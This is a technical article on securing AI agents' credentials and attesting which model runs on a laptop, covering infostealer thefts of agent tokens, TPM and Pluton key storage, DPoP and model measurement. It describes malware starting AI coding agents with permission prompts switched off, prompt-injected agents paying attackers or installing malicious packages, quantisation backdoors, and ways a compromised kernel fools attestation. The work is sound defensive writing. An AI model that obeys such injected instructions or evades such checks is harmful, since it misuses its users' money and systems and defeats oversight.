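In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. The malware took code-repository tokens and other keys from developers' machines. It also looked for AI command-line agents, started them with their permission prompts switched off, and had them search the disk for files worth stealing.

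Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, found a stolen copy of one person's entire configuration for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that runs on the user's computer. It included the token for the agent's gateway, the private key with which the device signed messages, and the agent's memory files. The Hacker News (2026) dates the discovery to February and links the theft to Vidar, an infostealer (malware that copies secrets and sends them to its operator) that criminals have used since 2018. The agent's folder matched the file extensions and folder names that Vidar collected, so Vidar copied it despite having no feature specific to OpenClaw.

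An attacker could use the gateway token to connect to the agent from outside only if the laptop exposed the right network port. The private key was probably the worse loss, because the attacker could use it to sign messages as the victim's device. OpenClaw had the signing key that a bound credential requires, but kept it in a readable file, device.json.

Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would soon write malware specifically for agents, and they did within months. *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (Vincent and Rousseau, 2026) describes a campaign that used 88 web domains to impersonate AI developer tools. Vincent and Rousseau, who work for a security vendor, call the campaign's infostealer the first built specifically to take API keys from coding assistants such as Cline and Continue.dev, but that is hard to check.

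By October the targets were much broader. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec found new versions of the Aoki infostealer taking Claude's settings file, two configuration files from OpenAI's Codex, and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini. Earlier versions targeted browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets, but not AI tools. *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) describes a stealer with similar targets that the security company Check Point calls Aokigahara. It may be the same malware.

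In *Signing in without actually signing in*, Okta, which sells login services, examined data from 5,871 infected machines. Criminals had released the data on Telegram in August 2026 as a free sample. According to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026), it contained 44,791 distinct JSON web tokens, a common format for login tokens, and Okta linked 555 of them to AI services. The data also contained 24 working API keys for AI services.

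Another 2,937 tokens in the batch were encrypted, most of them from OpenAI. A thief who can't read an encrypted token can still send it to the service, which decrypts it and lets the thief into the account until the token expires.

A stolen login token gets around two-factor authentication because the user has already passed that check. In September 2026, Arntz reported in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* that Anthropic had warned users about malware that steals session cookies to consume their paid usage. SOCRadar describes an attacker who had one user's working session data and faced no new two-factor challenge, although the attempt to misuse the account failed. The thieves took the cookies from the user's browser, without a breach at Anthropic.

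AI keys still make up only about 5% of the secrets that infostealers steal, against 46% for Amazon's cloud and roughly 10% for GitHub and other access tokens, according to figures from the cloud security company Wiz reported in IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026). But an agent that pushes code or manages servers also needs cloud and access credentials, so the 5% understates what a thief can get from its machine.

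### Keys that a chip creates and keeps

A TPM keeps a signing key from thieves by never giving it to software in usable form. The process has four steps:

1. The agent's installer asks the TPM for a new signing key and specifies that it must never leave this TPM.
2. The TPM generates the key pair with its own random number generator.
3. It encrypts the private half under a storage key that stays inside the chip, and returns the encrypted block together with the public half. Software usually saves the block on the disk, because a TPM has little room.
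4. When the agent needs a signature, software loads the block back into the TPM and sends a hash of the message. The TPM decrypts the key internally, signs the hash and returns only the signature.

An infostealer can copy the encrypted block, but the block is useless on any other machine, because only this TPM has the storage key.

Two attributes of the key matter to the payment service. fixedTPM means that nobody can transfer the key to another TPM. sensitiveDataOrigin means that the TPM generated the key itself, whereas an imported key might have copies elsewhere. The TPM can sign a statement about these attributes with its attestation key, and the payment service can check the statement before it registers the agent. Without this check, the service can confirm only that the laptop has some private key, which could be stored in a file like OpenClaw's.

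Apple's Secure Enclave likewise generates a signing key on the P-256 elliptic curve and gives the app an encrypted block that works only on that device. It does not import existing private keys, so an agent has to register a new public key with the service rather than move its old key in.

macOS and Windows differ in which programs may use a key. A Mac app can store its key in the keychain, which checks the code signature of any program that requests the key, so a trojan from another developer can't use the agent's key unless it takes over the agent or the operating system. Windows normally ties a key to the user's account, so a trojan running under that account can usually request signatures just as the agent does.

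### What Pluton adds

Microsoft lists Pluton, its built-in security processor, in these processor families:

| Chipmaker | Processors with Pluton |
|---|---|
| AMD | Ryzen 6000, 7000, 8000 and 9000, and Ryzen AI |
| Intel | Core Ultra 200V, Core Ultra Series 3 and Core Series 3 |
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3 and Snapdragon X |

Laptop makers can set up Pluton as the machine's TPM or run it alongside a separate TPM. Sakib (2025), in *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor*, says that all Copilot+ PCs have Pluton switched on by default, but a key created through the TPM could still be in a different chip. An IT department that wants its keys in Pluton has to check which TPM each model uses.

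Pluton stores keys much like any other TPM. It has its own processor core, memory and cryptographic circuits, and the main CPU can reach it only through a dedicated interface. Its main advantage is probably that its firmware is easier to keep up to date. Microsoft writes the firmware and delivers new versions through Windows Update, and Windows loads the latest one when it starts. Many other TPMs get fixes through the laptop maker's firmware updates, which people often put off. Pluton also does not load old, vulnerable versions of its firmware.

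Microsoft has rewritten the base of that firmware in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. Sakib explains the choice by noting that in 2019 such errors accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which Microsoft assigned an official number. The first machines to use the new firmware were Copilot+ PCs with AMD Ryzen AI or Intel Core Ultra Series 2 processors.

Microsoft's claims for Pluton have become more modest over time. When it announced the chip, Microsoft (2020) wrote that attackers could not remove keys even with malware installed or the PC in their hands, and that even Pluton's own firmware would never see the keys. Its current documentation says only that removing information is "significantly harder". Sakib writes that the firmware uses hardware key storage "if available" to keep keys safe from compromised firmware, so that protection may differ from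 chip to chip. (The physical and firmware attacks that have worked against TPMs come up later, with the other attacks on this hardware.)

On recent Intel laptops, Pluton's firmware runs on the Partner Security Engine, described in *Intel® Partner Security Engine* (Aggarwal, 2025). The engine starts from its own unchangeable boot code and has its own random number generator, key storage and fuses. Intel has also given it regions of flash and main memory that other parts of the chip cannot access. Microsoft's code, in turn, cannot read Intel's secrets or the rest of the laptop's memory.

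The engine has counters that only go up, which let its firmware detect when someone has restored an old copy of its saved data, for example to revive a deleted key. Intel also lets partners generate device secrets outside Intel's factories, so a customer doesn't have to trust Intel alone with them. Once a manufacturer has set the engine up for one partner's firmware, nobody can switch it to another's.

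Windows programs normally access protected keys through a component called a key storage provider. In January 2025, Sakib announced one for Pluton that would work even on machines where Pluton isn't the TPM. It would also prevent some accidents, such as a reset of the security processor wiping an application's keys without warning.

The Microsoft Pluton Cryptographic Provider does not seem to have reached ordinary developers. After an update in July 2025, some PCs logged an error that the provider had failed to load, and Microsoft said the error came from a feature still under development. Microsoft's *NCryptOpenStorageProvider function (ncrypt.h)*, the reference page for opening a key store, lists built-in providers for software keys, smart cards and TPMs but none for Pluton, though the page could be out of date. Until Microsoft documents the provider, a developer who wants an agent's key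 in Pluton should use the TPM provider on a laptop that has Pluton as its TPM.

### Keys behind the Windows hypervisor

Windows also has a middle option that uses virtualization-based security (VBS). The key stays in main memory, but the Windows hypervisor prevents the normal operating system from accessing it.

By default, Windows keeps software keys in the memory of a system process called the Local Security Authority. *Advancing key protection in Windows using VBS* (emilyzhang, 2024), a post on Microsoft's Windows blog, explains that an attacker with administrator rights can steal keys from there. A VBS-protected key is kept in an isolated process instead. Programs can request signatures, but the private key never enters memory that the main kernel can read. A TPM key encrypts it on disk, so a copied file can't be decrypted on another machine.

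These keys are faster than TPM keys because the main CPU performs the cryptographic operations. The extra speed could matter for an agent that signs hundreds of requests a minute, but it would make little difference to a payment agent. The post still recommends keeping keys in a security processor wherever possible.

Developers can easily lose this protection by accident. When a program creates a key, it can set a flag to require VBS or a flag to prefer it. According to Microsoft, the "prefer" flag produces an ordinary software key if VBS is unavailable. An agent that uses this flag could run without errors on many laptops but have well-protected keys on only some of them. With the "require" flag, key creation returns an error if VBS is unavailable. Microsoft's reference page still labels both flags as prerelease, even though the feature entered preview in February 2024.

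A VBS enclave protects the developer's own code as well as a key. Microsoft describes it as a software-based trusted execution environment inside a host application. For example, the part of the agent that formats and signs payment orders could run in an enclave, with the rest outside. The enclave's code has to treat all input from the rest of the agent as possibly hostile, because malware may control it. A developer also needs an account with Microsoft's signing service and a fairly recent version of Windows 11.

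VBS keys and enclaves both depend on the hypervisor, so a flaw in it or in the secure kernel could expose everything they protect. Microsoft notes that the enclaves need no special hardware, which makes them widely available. VBS key protection also requires a TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved startup code. Neowin's *Microsoft is making Windows 11 23H2, 22H2 less secure than 24H2* (2025) reports that Microsoft dropped enclave support on older Windows 11 versions and, in January 2025, patched an enclave flaw that could let a local attacker gain privileges.

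| Where the key is | Can an attacker with administrator rights copy it? | Can malware in the employee's account use it in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file | Yes | Yes |
| Windows software key | Yes | Usually |
| VBS-protected key | Not without a flaw in the isolation | Usually |
| TPM, Pluton or Secure Enclave | Not without a flaw in the chip | Usually on Windows; on a Mac, the keychain can limit the key to one developer's apps |

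### Replacing bearer credentials

The best way to protect an API key is to replace it with a bound credential. The two common ways to do this both let the private key stay in a TPM or Secure Enclave.

The first is mutual TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the laptop also presents a certificate and signs part of the connection setup with the matching private key. The login server can put a hash of that certificate into the access token it issues. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the private key, because the payment service checks that the hash matches the certificate on the connection. Mutual TLS often fails on company networks where a security appliance decrypts and re-encrypts traffic, because the laptop's connection ends at the appliance.

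The second is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which the IETF standardised in 2023. It puts the proof into each request rather than into the connection:

proof = signature over (method, address, time, unique ID, H(token))

The method is the type of web request, such as POST. The proof also carries the agent's public key, and the access token contains a hash of that key. The payment service checks that the signature is valid, that the key matches the hash in the token, and that the method and address match the request. It also rejects proofs that are too old and can reject a proof whose ID it has seen before.

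The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the amount and recipient of a payment order. Malware that can change a request before it leaves the laptop could therefore replace the recipient without invalidating the proof. To prevent this, a payment service should also require a signature over the order itself.

Malware could also have the TPM sign many proofs with future dates and use them after the company has cleaned the laptop. DPoP has an optional defence in which the service supplies a fresh random number that each proof must contain. Services that handle money should turn it on.

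Google has added Device Bound Session Credentials to Chrome. The browser proves that it holds a device key whenever it renews its session cookie, so a stolen cookie soon stops working. This could reduce the cookie thefts described above, but it won't help a command-line agent that keeps its token in a file.

### Protecting the secrets that remain

Many services accept only a plain API key, and the company can't change that by itself. But it can have the TPM seal the key so that it can be decrypted only on this laptop and only after an approved startup. Sealing protects the key from someone who copies the file or starts the laptop from another disk. It doesn't stop a trojan that runs under the employee's account after a normal startup, because the PCRs still have the right values and Windows may let the trojan request the key too.

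An unsealed API key is readable in main memory. The company can limit the exposure by giving the key to a small separate program that adds it to outgoing requests, so that the agent never sees it. That program should run under a different account from the agent, or the trojan could read the program's memory. A later section explains how such programs can release credentials one action at a time.

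Memory files need similar protection. The agent can encrypt them under a key that the TPM seals, so that any copies an infostealer takes are unreadable on other machines. Malware on the same machine may still be able to read them when the agent decrypts them for use. A company should probably also limit what the agent records, because the stolen OpenClaw memory files may well have included private messages and calendar entries.

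The company can require a fingerprint or PIN before the chip uses a key for something dangerous. For example, the agent could have one key for small payments and another, which requires the employee's fingerprint, for payments above 200 euros. Malware could still request a signature for a large payment, but the chip would not sign until the employee approved.

TPMs also limit how fast an attacker can guess a PIN. Windows configures a TPM 2.0 to lock after 32 wrong attempts and then allow about one more every ten minutes. At that rate, guessing a random six-digit PIN would take about nine and a half years on average. But malware that records keystrokes can capture the PIN as the employee types it. A fingerprint avoids this if the sensor and the matching software are well protected. Microsoft's *New Windows 11 features strengthen security to address evolving cyberthreat landscape* (2024) describes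 Enhanced Sign-in Security, which uses VBS and the TPM to provide this protection.

The person approving a payment also has to see the amount and recipient. The TPM receives only a hash and has no screen, so ordinary software displays these details. Malware that controls this software could show a payment of 250 euros to a known supplier and have the TPM sign a different one. If the agent triggers twenty prompts a day, the employee will also likely start approving them without reading, so it makes sense to require a fingerprint only for a few actions that are hard to undo.

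**Short lifetimes** limit the damage from a copied token. A thief who copies a ten-minute token at a random moment can use it for five minutes on average. That is usually too short for criminals who collect tokens in bulk and sell them later, but not for malware that uses each token immediately. In the batch Okta studied, 1,843 tokens were still valid on the day of the release.

Short token lifetimes give little protection if the agent renews its tokens with a long-lived secret stored in the same folder, because a thief will copy the secret too. Renewal should require a signature from the hardware-bound key. Short lifetimes also make the agent somewhat less reliable, since it will lose access within minutes if it can't reach the login server.

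### The payment key, copied and bound

Suppose the payment service gives the company's agent an ordinary API key, and the installer writes it to a settings file. An employee downloads a game that contains a trojan. The trojan runs under the employee's account, so it can find the file and send a copy to the attacker within seconds, without administrator rights.

From then on the thief can order payments from another country while the laptop is switched off, or sell the key to someone else. Removing the trojan or wiping the disk doesn't help, because the key keeps working until somebody notices the theft and cancels it. The payment service could restrict the key to the company's network addresses, which would block many thieves, but this is awkward for employees who travel with their laptops.

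Suppose the agent has a hardware-bound key instead. During installation, the TPM creates the key and signs a statement that the key cannot leave the chip, and the payment service registers the public half. The agent uses ten-minute access tokens, and the TPM signs a fresh proof for each request. The same trojan copies the token and the encrypted key block, but neither works on the thief's computer.

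The trojan is still on the laptop and can request signatures from the TPM by calling the same Windows functions as the agent, under the same user account. The TPM receives a valid request to sign a hash and signs it. Sakib writes that Pluton "does not control or intercept execution of any code on the CPU cores", and the same is true of other TPMs.

The thief can even prepare the payment order elsewhere, use the trojan only to get it signed, and then send it to the payment service from their own computer with a valid proof attached. A hardware-bound key shows that the chip took part, but not that the request came from the laptop's network connection or from the approved agent.

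The company is still much better off than if the thief had copied the key. The thief can't sell the key and can get signatures only while the laptop is on and the trojan is running. Each signature also gives security software another chance to detect the attack. Removing the trojan ends the thief's access, except through any token and signed proofs that remain valid for a few minutes. But it doesn't reverse payments the thief has already made, and a few minutes may be enough to make large ones.

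### When the agent itself makes the bad request

An attacker who can mislead the agent does not need the trojan. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. An email might say that a supplier has changed banks and that the agent should pay the open invoice to a new account. If the agent follows this instruction, it prepares the payment order, and the TPM signs the order with a key that nobody has stolen or copied.

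Every hardware check passes in this case because the laptop started normally, the agent is the approved version and the signature is genuine. Moving the key to a better chip would not help, because the program misusing the key is the one authorized to use it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with real authority that an outsider has tricked into misusing it.

Loupia (2026), in *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, reports that a text file in a customer's Downloads folder led a coding agent to install a malicious software package. Researchers at Forever Security reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, and there was no software flaw to patch.

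That attack also shows how a misled agent can lead to ordinary key theft. A malicious package running under the user's account can read the same files as any infostealer. If the agent's credentials are API keys in a settings file, one misleading text file could lead to the theft of all of them. If the keys were hardware-bound, the package could request signatures until someone removed it, but it could not copy the keys.

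The fingerprint requirement helps more against the agent's mistake than against a trojan, because the mistake doesn't affect the software that displays the payment. An employee who sees an unfamiliar account number has a real chance to refuse. Nobody checks payments below 200 euros, so the payment service should also cap daily spending with this key.

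## Proving which model is running

With a hardware-bound key, the payment service can check which laptop signed an order, but not which model wrote it. An employee may have replaced the approved model with a smaller, faster one, or malware may have altered the weights. To rule this out, the laptop would have to measure everything from its startup firmware to the model's instructions, and sign the result. Ordinary laptops do this well up to the operating system. To measure the rest, a company has to add its own software, and an attacker who controls the kernel can falsify what that software records.

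### From power-on to the verifier's answer

In steps 1 to 7 of the full procedure, software hashes each item and extends a PCR with the result before anything uses the item. The last column shows how far today's laptops carry out the procedure.

| Step | What has to happen | On today's laptops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Firmware and bootloader | Startup code hashes the firmware, which hashes the bootloader | Standard |
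| 2. Operating system | The bootloader hashes the kernel and the drivers needed for startup | Standard |
| 3. NPU driver | The operating system hashes the driver before loading it | Not reliably in the boot record |
| 4. NPU firmware | The driver or the security processor hashes the firmware | No documented measurement |
| 5. Inference program | The operating system hashes the program that runs the model | Needs extra setup |
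| 6. Weights and tokenizer | The operating system or the inference program hashes the files | Needs extra setup |
| 7. System prompt and tool list | The agent hashes its instructions and the list of tools it may use | Needs custom code |
| 8. Quote | The verifier sends a fresh nonce, and the TPM signs it together with the PCRs | Standard |
| 9. Comparison | The verifier replays the log and compares each entry with an expected value | Standard for startup, but not for models |

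Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* describes how Windows measures the firmware and then each Windows and antimalware component as it loads. Logs of such measurements can be long. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows one from a Linux PC with 136 events, all in registers used for startup.

The Windows bootloader loads the drivers that the machine needs before it can use its disk. Microsoft's *ELAM Driver Requirements* lists these as disk, volume, file system and bus drivers, among others. The NPU driver is easy to overlook because it will normally load later, since Windows doesn't need the NPU that early. Microsoft's cloud verifier turns the boot record into claims such as whether Secure Boot was on, whether debugging was off and whether VBS was running, but none of the listed claims concerns an AI model.

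Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash files that programs open long after startup, and it uses PCR 10 to protect its log. An administrator could have IMA cover the folder that holds the model. But the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which lists the common uses of each register, has no entry for models, so every company would have to choose its own convention.

A company could also write a startup script that hashes the model and passes the result to a tool in systemd, the software that starts services on most Linux systems. The tool extends a PCR with any string it receives. TPMs typically have only 24 PCRs, and Linux already uses most of them, so Poettering (2024) proposed creating more registers in the TPM's small permanent memory. systemd has supported these extra registers since version 259.

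A register that holds the model's hash should hold little else. To seal a key to the approved model, the company has to calculate the final PCR value in advance, so the files must be measured in a fixed order and only once. If an agent crashes, restarts and measures its model again, the value changes and the agent can't use its key until the laptop reboots. systemd avoids the same problem with logins by measuring each user only once per boot.

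The tokenizer, system prompt and tool list are tiny files, but they matter about as much as the weights. The tokenizer turns text into the numbers the model reads. The system prompt holds the agent's standing instructions. An attacker who adds one sentence to it, such as "treat invoices from this supplier as approved", doesn't need to change the model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore includes the system prompt in the signed evidence for each answer, along with the model, the inputs and the output.

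Step 9 depends on someone publishing the expected values. Firmware makers can publish theirs in a reference integrity manifest, a signed list of the measurements a healthy machine should produce. Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* lists the lack of an equivalent for weights and adapters (small add-on files that modify a model) among the gaps that only standards work can close.

### Testing the "model-attestation gap"

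A June 2026 note, *NPU attestation*, calls the missing part of this chain the "model-attestation gap". It concerns Copilot+ PCs and lists five things that evidence about a local model should cover:

1. the NPU and its firmware revision
2. the driver or runtime that sends it work
3. the hash of the model, including its quantised weights
4. the preprocessing, including the tokenizer
5. a single quote with a nonce that ties all of these together

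According to the note, today's machines handle the first two well, the third partly and the last two hardly at all.

The note is right about the model but overstates what can be verified about the NPU. AMD's and Intel's published drivers identify the NPU's firmware only by a version number, which is not signed. The NPU driver may also be missing from the boot record. A verifier could look for it there, since Microsoft publishes example policies that search the record for a driver by its file path.

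As a remedy, the note proposes that the NPU's firmware hash the weights as it streams them into the chip, then extend a PCR with the hash. This would be better than hashing a file on the disk, because the hash would cover the weights the NPU received. But none of the laptop NPUs has a documented connection to the TPM, so the hash would probably have to travel through the kernel. The verifier would also need a measurement of the NPU firmware, because that firmware computes the hash. Finally, the NPU rereads nearly all the weights for every word, so a hash from the first pass would not show which weights it used on the second.

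The note overstates Pluton's role when it says Pluton does something similar for operating system components. Software on the CPU takes those measurements, and Pluton only stores and signs them.

### Four files and one swap

Suppose the laptop extends an empty PCR with four files: the inference program, the weights, the tokenizer and the system prompt. Real PCR values usually have 64 hexadecimal digits, so the arithmetic is easier to follow with a toy hash that gives three-digit numbers:

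PCR_new = last three digits of (31 × PCR_old + measurement)

| File | Approved measurement | PCR | Measurement after the swap | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runner.exe | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| weights.gguf | 731 | 503 | 158 | 930 |
| tokenizer.json | 638 | 231 | 638 | 468 |
| prompt.txt | 284 | **445** | 284 | **792** |

In the second row, for example, 31 × 412 + 731 = 13,503, which leaves 503. The two runs start with only the weights different, but that difference changes every later value. The verifier expects 445, receives 792 and rejects the laptop. The log shows which file caused the change.

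With the toy hash, an attacker whose register stands at 792 can extend it once more with 893 and get back to 445, because 31 × 792 + 893 = 25,445. Finding such a number for SHA-256, the hash that TPMs commonly use, would take about 2^256 attempts.

The CPU does the hashing and sends the TPM only the 32-byte result. A core with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash roughly 2 gigabytes a second, so an 8-gigabyte model takes about 4 seconds if the disk keeps up. If the disk reads only half a gigabyte a second, it takes 16 seconds. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing each layer of a large model separately and then combining the results. Several cores could then share the work.

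Hashing the weights at startup takes a few seconds, which is tolerable, but hashing them again for every word the model generates is impractical. At ten words a second, that would mean hashing about 80 gigabytes a second, which would fully occupy roughly 40 processor cores. Practical schemes therefore measure the weights once or check samples of them.

### When the kernel records the wrong file

The main limit of this procedure is that a measurement is only as trustworthy as the code that takes it. Suppose malware takes over the kernel after a normal startup. When the inference program opens weights.gguf, the kernel hashes the approved file and extends the PCR with 731, but gives the program a different file. The PCR still ends at 445, the TPM signs a genuine quote with a fresh nonce, and the verifier accepts it.

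The malware doesn't even need a copy of the approved file, because a TPM accepts whatever hash the software sends and the expected value is often public. The resulting quote is genuine, and the TPM has worked as designed. A later section covers forged quotes.

Signing each answer doesn't prove which model produced it either. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system whose server can sign every prediction together with the hash of the registered model, but acknowledges that this "does not prevent a compromised server from running a different model".

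Windows makes its kernel harder to take over. According to Microsoft, the Windows hypervisor can ensure that kernel memory becomes executable only after a code check, and that no page is writable and executable at the same time. But these restrictions cover code and not the model's weights, which are data. An attacker who can write to memory through a flawed driver could alter the weights without running any unapproved code in the kernel.

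A better answer is to take the measurement somewhere that the kernel doesn't control, such as a TEE. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, built a system of this kind on an eight-core Arm processor running Android. The TEE had 512 megabytes of memory, far too little for the larger models, so it checked samples:

1. Before shipping, the vendor adjusts the weights slightly, so that each layer produces a hidden watermark in response to certain secret inputs.
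2. While the model runs, a timer in the TEE starts a check every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).
3. The TEE picks a few layers at random and gets copies of them.
4. It feeds them the secret inputs and stops the model if any watermark is wrong.

For a model with 36 layers and 4 layers per check, an attacker who has replaced 4 layers escapes one check with this probability:

C(32,4) / C(36,4) ≈ 0.61

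C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose 4 layers out of n. A conversation of 1,000 tokens includes ten checks, so the chance of escaping all of them is 0.61^10, or about 0.7%. By the same formula, an attacker who has replaced only one layer would escape all ten checks about 31% of the time.

The checks slowed the models by 8% to 9% on average, whereas running them entirely inside the TEE slowed them by 473% to 626%. But an attacker could run a different model while keeping the genuine one in memory for the TEE to examine. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues have a hypervisor track which memory pages the running model uses, relying on information from the operating system that they assume is correct. Their system can therefore protect a device maker from a reseller who swaps the model, but not from a compromised kernel.

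### Changes after the check

An accurate measurement of the weight file can soon become wrong. Many inference programs map the file into memory, so the operating system reads each part from the disk only when the model needs it, and may drop parts to free memory and read them again later. Someone who changes the file after the laptop has hashed it can therefore change the running model.

PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for training data, on a server with Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100. If a dataset fits in protected memory, the system hashes it once as it loads. If the data stays on an untrusted disk, the system measures each record whenever the program reads it. On a laptop, it would be simpler to copy the weights into memory, hash that copy and never read the file again, though this would keep up to 8 gigabytes of memory occupied.

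That still leaves attacks on the copy in memory. An attacker may also redirect an agent that chooses between several models, so that a weaker one answers. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, object that existing attestation captures only a snapshot of how the protected environment started. Their alternative, EVOLVE, produces evidence about each request:

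1. A compiler tool rewrites the program so that almost every write to memory, and every function call whose target isn't fixed in advance, goes through a small monitor.
2. When a request arrives, the monitor stores the input and notes which model should handle it.
3. If unauthorised code writes to the output, the monitor changes a status flag from 1 to 0.
4. The monitor ties the input, the output and the flag to a report that the hardware signs.

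With EVOLVE, a request took on average 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. Both models are much smaller than a language model. EVOLVE also needs a kind of protected virtual machine that AI laptops don't offer. Its monitor covers only writes by the CPU, so an NPU that writes its results directly to memory would need separate protection.

Repeating the check is the realistic measure for a laptop. Hashing 8 gigabytes every ten minutes would use less than 1% of one core's time. Rechecking the NPU's firmware after sleep, when AMD's driver reloads it, would also be sensible. If the schedule were predictable, malware could restore the approved file just before each check, so the timing should be random.

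### Forwarding the challenge to a clean machine

Forwarding works with a TPM as well as with a GPU. A compromised laptop can pass the verifier's nonce to a clean laptop, whose TPM signs a quote containing the nonce while it is still fresh. The compromised laptop then presents that quote as its own.

The simplest defence is to register each laptop's attestation key when the company buys the laptop, and then to accept only quotes signed with that key for that laptop. Microsoft's health attestation service likewise checks that the management server is connected to the same device that supplied the evidence.

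The company can also tie the quote to the connection. The agent creates its connection key in the TPM, and the attestation key signs a statement that both keys are in the same chip. The agent uses the connection key to connect to the payment service. A clean laptop elsewhere could still answer the challenge, but the connection would have to run through that laptop as well. If the TPM also lets the connection key sign only while the PCRs hold the approved values, a laptop that started with other software can't use the key.

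These defences work well against malware but less well against an owner with two registered laptops. The owner could write a payment order with an unapproved model on one laptop and have the approved agent on the other sign it. To stop this, the approved agent would have to sign only orders that its own model produced.

### One weight file, many compiled versions

Publishers often release a single weight file, but an NPU rarely runs it unchanged. Someone first has to quantise the model (round its weights to fewer bits), and the chip vendor's compiler then rearranges the quantised model for a particular NPU. The final file can depend on the chip, the compiler version and the settings, and each variant has its own hash. With four chip families, three compiler versions and five releases of one model, a verifier would need 60 expected hashes.

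Messous (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends hashing the model file rather than the weights in memory. Hashing the publisher's original file keeps the list of expected values short, but provides no evidence about the compiled copy that the NPU uses.

Sharif proposes a signed record for every quantised copy of a model. It contains hashes of the original weights, the copy and the conversion tool, along with the size of the rounding error in each layer. A verifier can reject a copy if one layer's error is unusually large.

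This should catch someone who edits a few layers heavily during the conversion. It would probably miss an attacker who prepares the original weights so that ordinary rounding brings out harmful behaviour, because all the rounding errors would then look normal. The threat seems serious, because Sharif cites research in which attackers planted harmful behaviour in quantised models with a success rate of 88.7%, and the models passed the standard security checks.

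A publisher could avoid much of this by doing the conversion itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues' framework, built on TDX and the H100, can quantise a model inside protected hardware and sign a record linking the input to the output, with less than 11% overhead for common operations. The publisher could then ship one compiled version for each chip family, along with its expected hash.

### Who made the model

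A measurement identifies a file, whereas provenance is signed evidence of who produced the file and how. The value 445 in the worked example is useless until someone trustworthy states which files should produce it. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, supports model signing through Sigstore, a public signing service. The publisher hashes the model's files and signs the list of hashes. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature and the files. Sigstore can also enter the signature in a public log, which makes it harder for a publisher to secretly give one customer a special version, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the model.

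A laptop can store a signed model and run a different one, so a signature does not show which model is running. According to Sharif, Sigstore's signatures cover stored model files but not the training data or the model's outputs.

Some projects try to record more of the model's history. The Future of Life Institute describes a demonstration that uses TPMs to bind the inputs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to its outputs, so that others can check which data and starting model went into the result. *TAIBOM* (2025) explains why the software bill of materials, a list of components that the software industry already uses, doesn't fit AI well. A model depends on datasets and other models as well as code, and the links between them are loose and change over time.

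### Formats for the evidence

Three standards could help to carry this evidence from the chip to the verifier. They solve different parts of the problem.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) gives a small chip an identity without a full TPM. The chip holds a secret of its own. At each stage of startup, it combines the current secret with a hash of the next program and passes on only the result:

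secret_next = H(secret_now || hash of next program)

The chip derives its signing keys from these secrets. If someone changes the firmware, the chip derives different keys and can no longer sign as the approved version. An NPU with DICE could therefore prove which firmware it is running, which is the missing step 4, but no vendor documents this for a laptop NPU. Legitimate updates also change the keys, so the chip needs a certificate that links the new keys to its permanent identity.

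The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) governs communication between a computer and its components. The computer can use it to request an accelerator's certificate and measurements, and then open an encrypted session with the accelerator. According to the Trusted Computing Group, new accelerators support SPDM, and the session's endpoint can be inside a protected virtual machine, which excludes the host operating system from the session.

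The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF published in April 2025 as RFC 9711, is a common format for signed claims. A token can hold a nonce, a device identifier and nested tokens. Messous proposes additional claims for AI agents, including the hash of the weights, the hash of the policy on inputs and a list of the web addresses the agent may call. An agent with two models would report each model in its own nested token, and different owners could sign these tokens.

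An agent that reports its own model hash could put in any value, even in a standard format, so in Messous's design a trusted layer beneath the agent reports the hash. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future* calls for an agent's identity to depend on a measurement of its code rather than on a shared secret. For an agent that runs on a language model, that measurement would have to include the weights and the prompt, or the agent could change models and keep its identity.

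Other drafts from 2026 concern individual answers and actions. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) defines a signed receipt that ties the model's identity to hashes of the input and output, and to evidence about the machine. The receipt is only evidence, so a verifier still has to check the machine separately. *AI Attestation Receipts* (IETF, 2026) warns that a public key included in a receipt lets a verifier check that nobody has altered the receipt, but not who issued it. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) combines a record of an agent's actions with attestation of the device.

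All of these are proposals, so a vendor that advertises support for one is not yet following a standard. An IETF draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it, and the versions by Messous and Sharif expired in August and October 2026.

### What the evidence reveals about the owner

Every TPM has a unique endorsement key. Microsoft's *Explore TPM-trusted attestation* describes a service that uses this key to recognise approved servers. This is reasonable when a company checks its own machines, but an outside website could use the same key to track the owner. Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026), in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, warn of "coercive" uses, in which a malicious verifier or relying party uses attestation to extract information that a device would not otherwise disclose.

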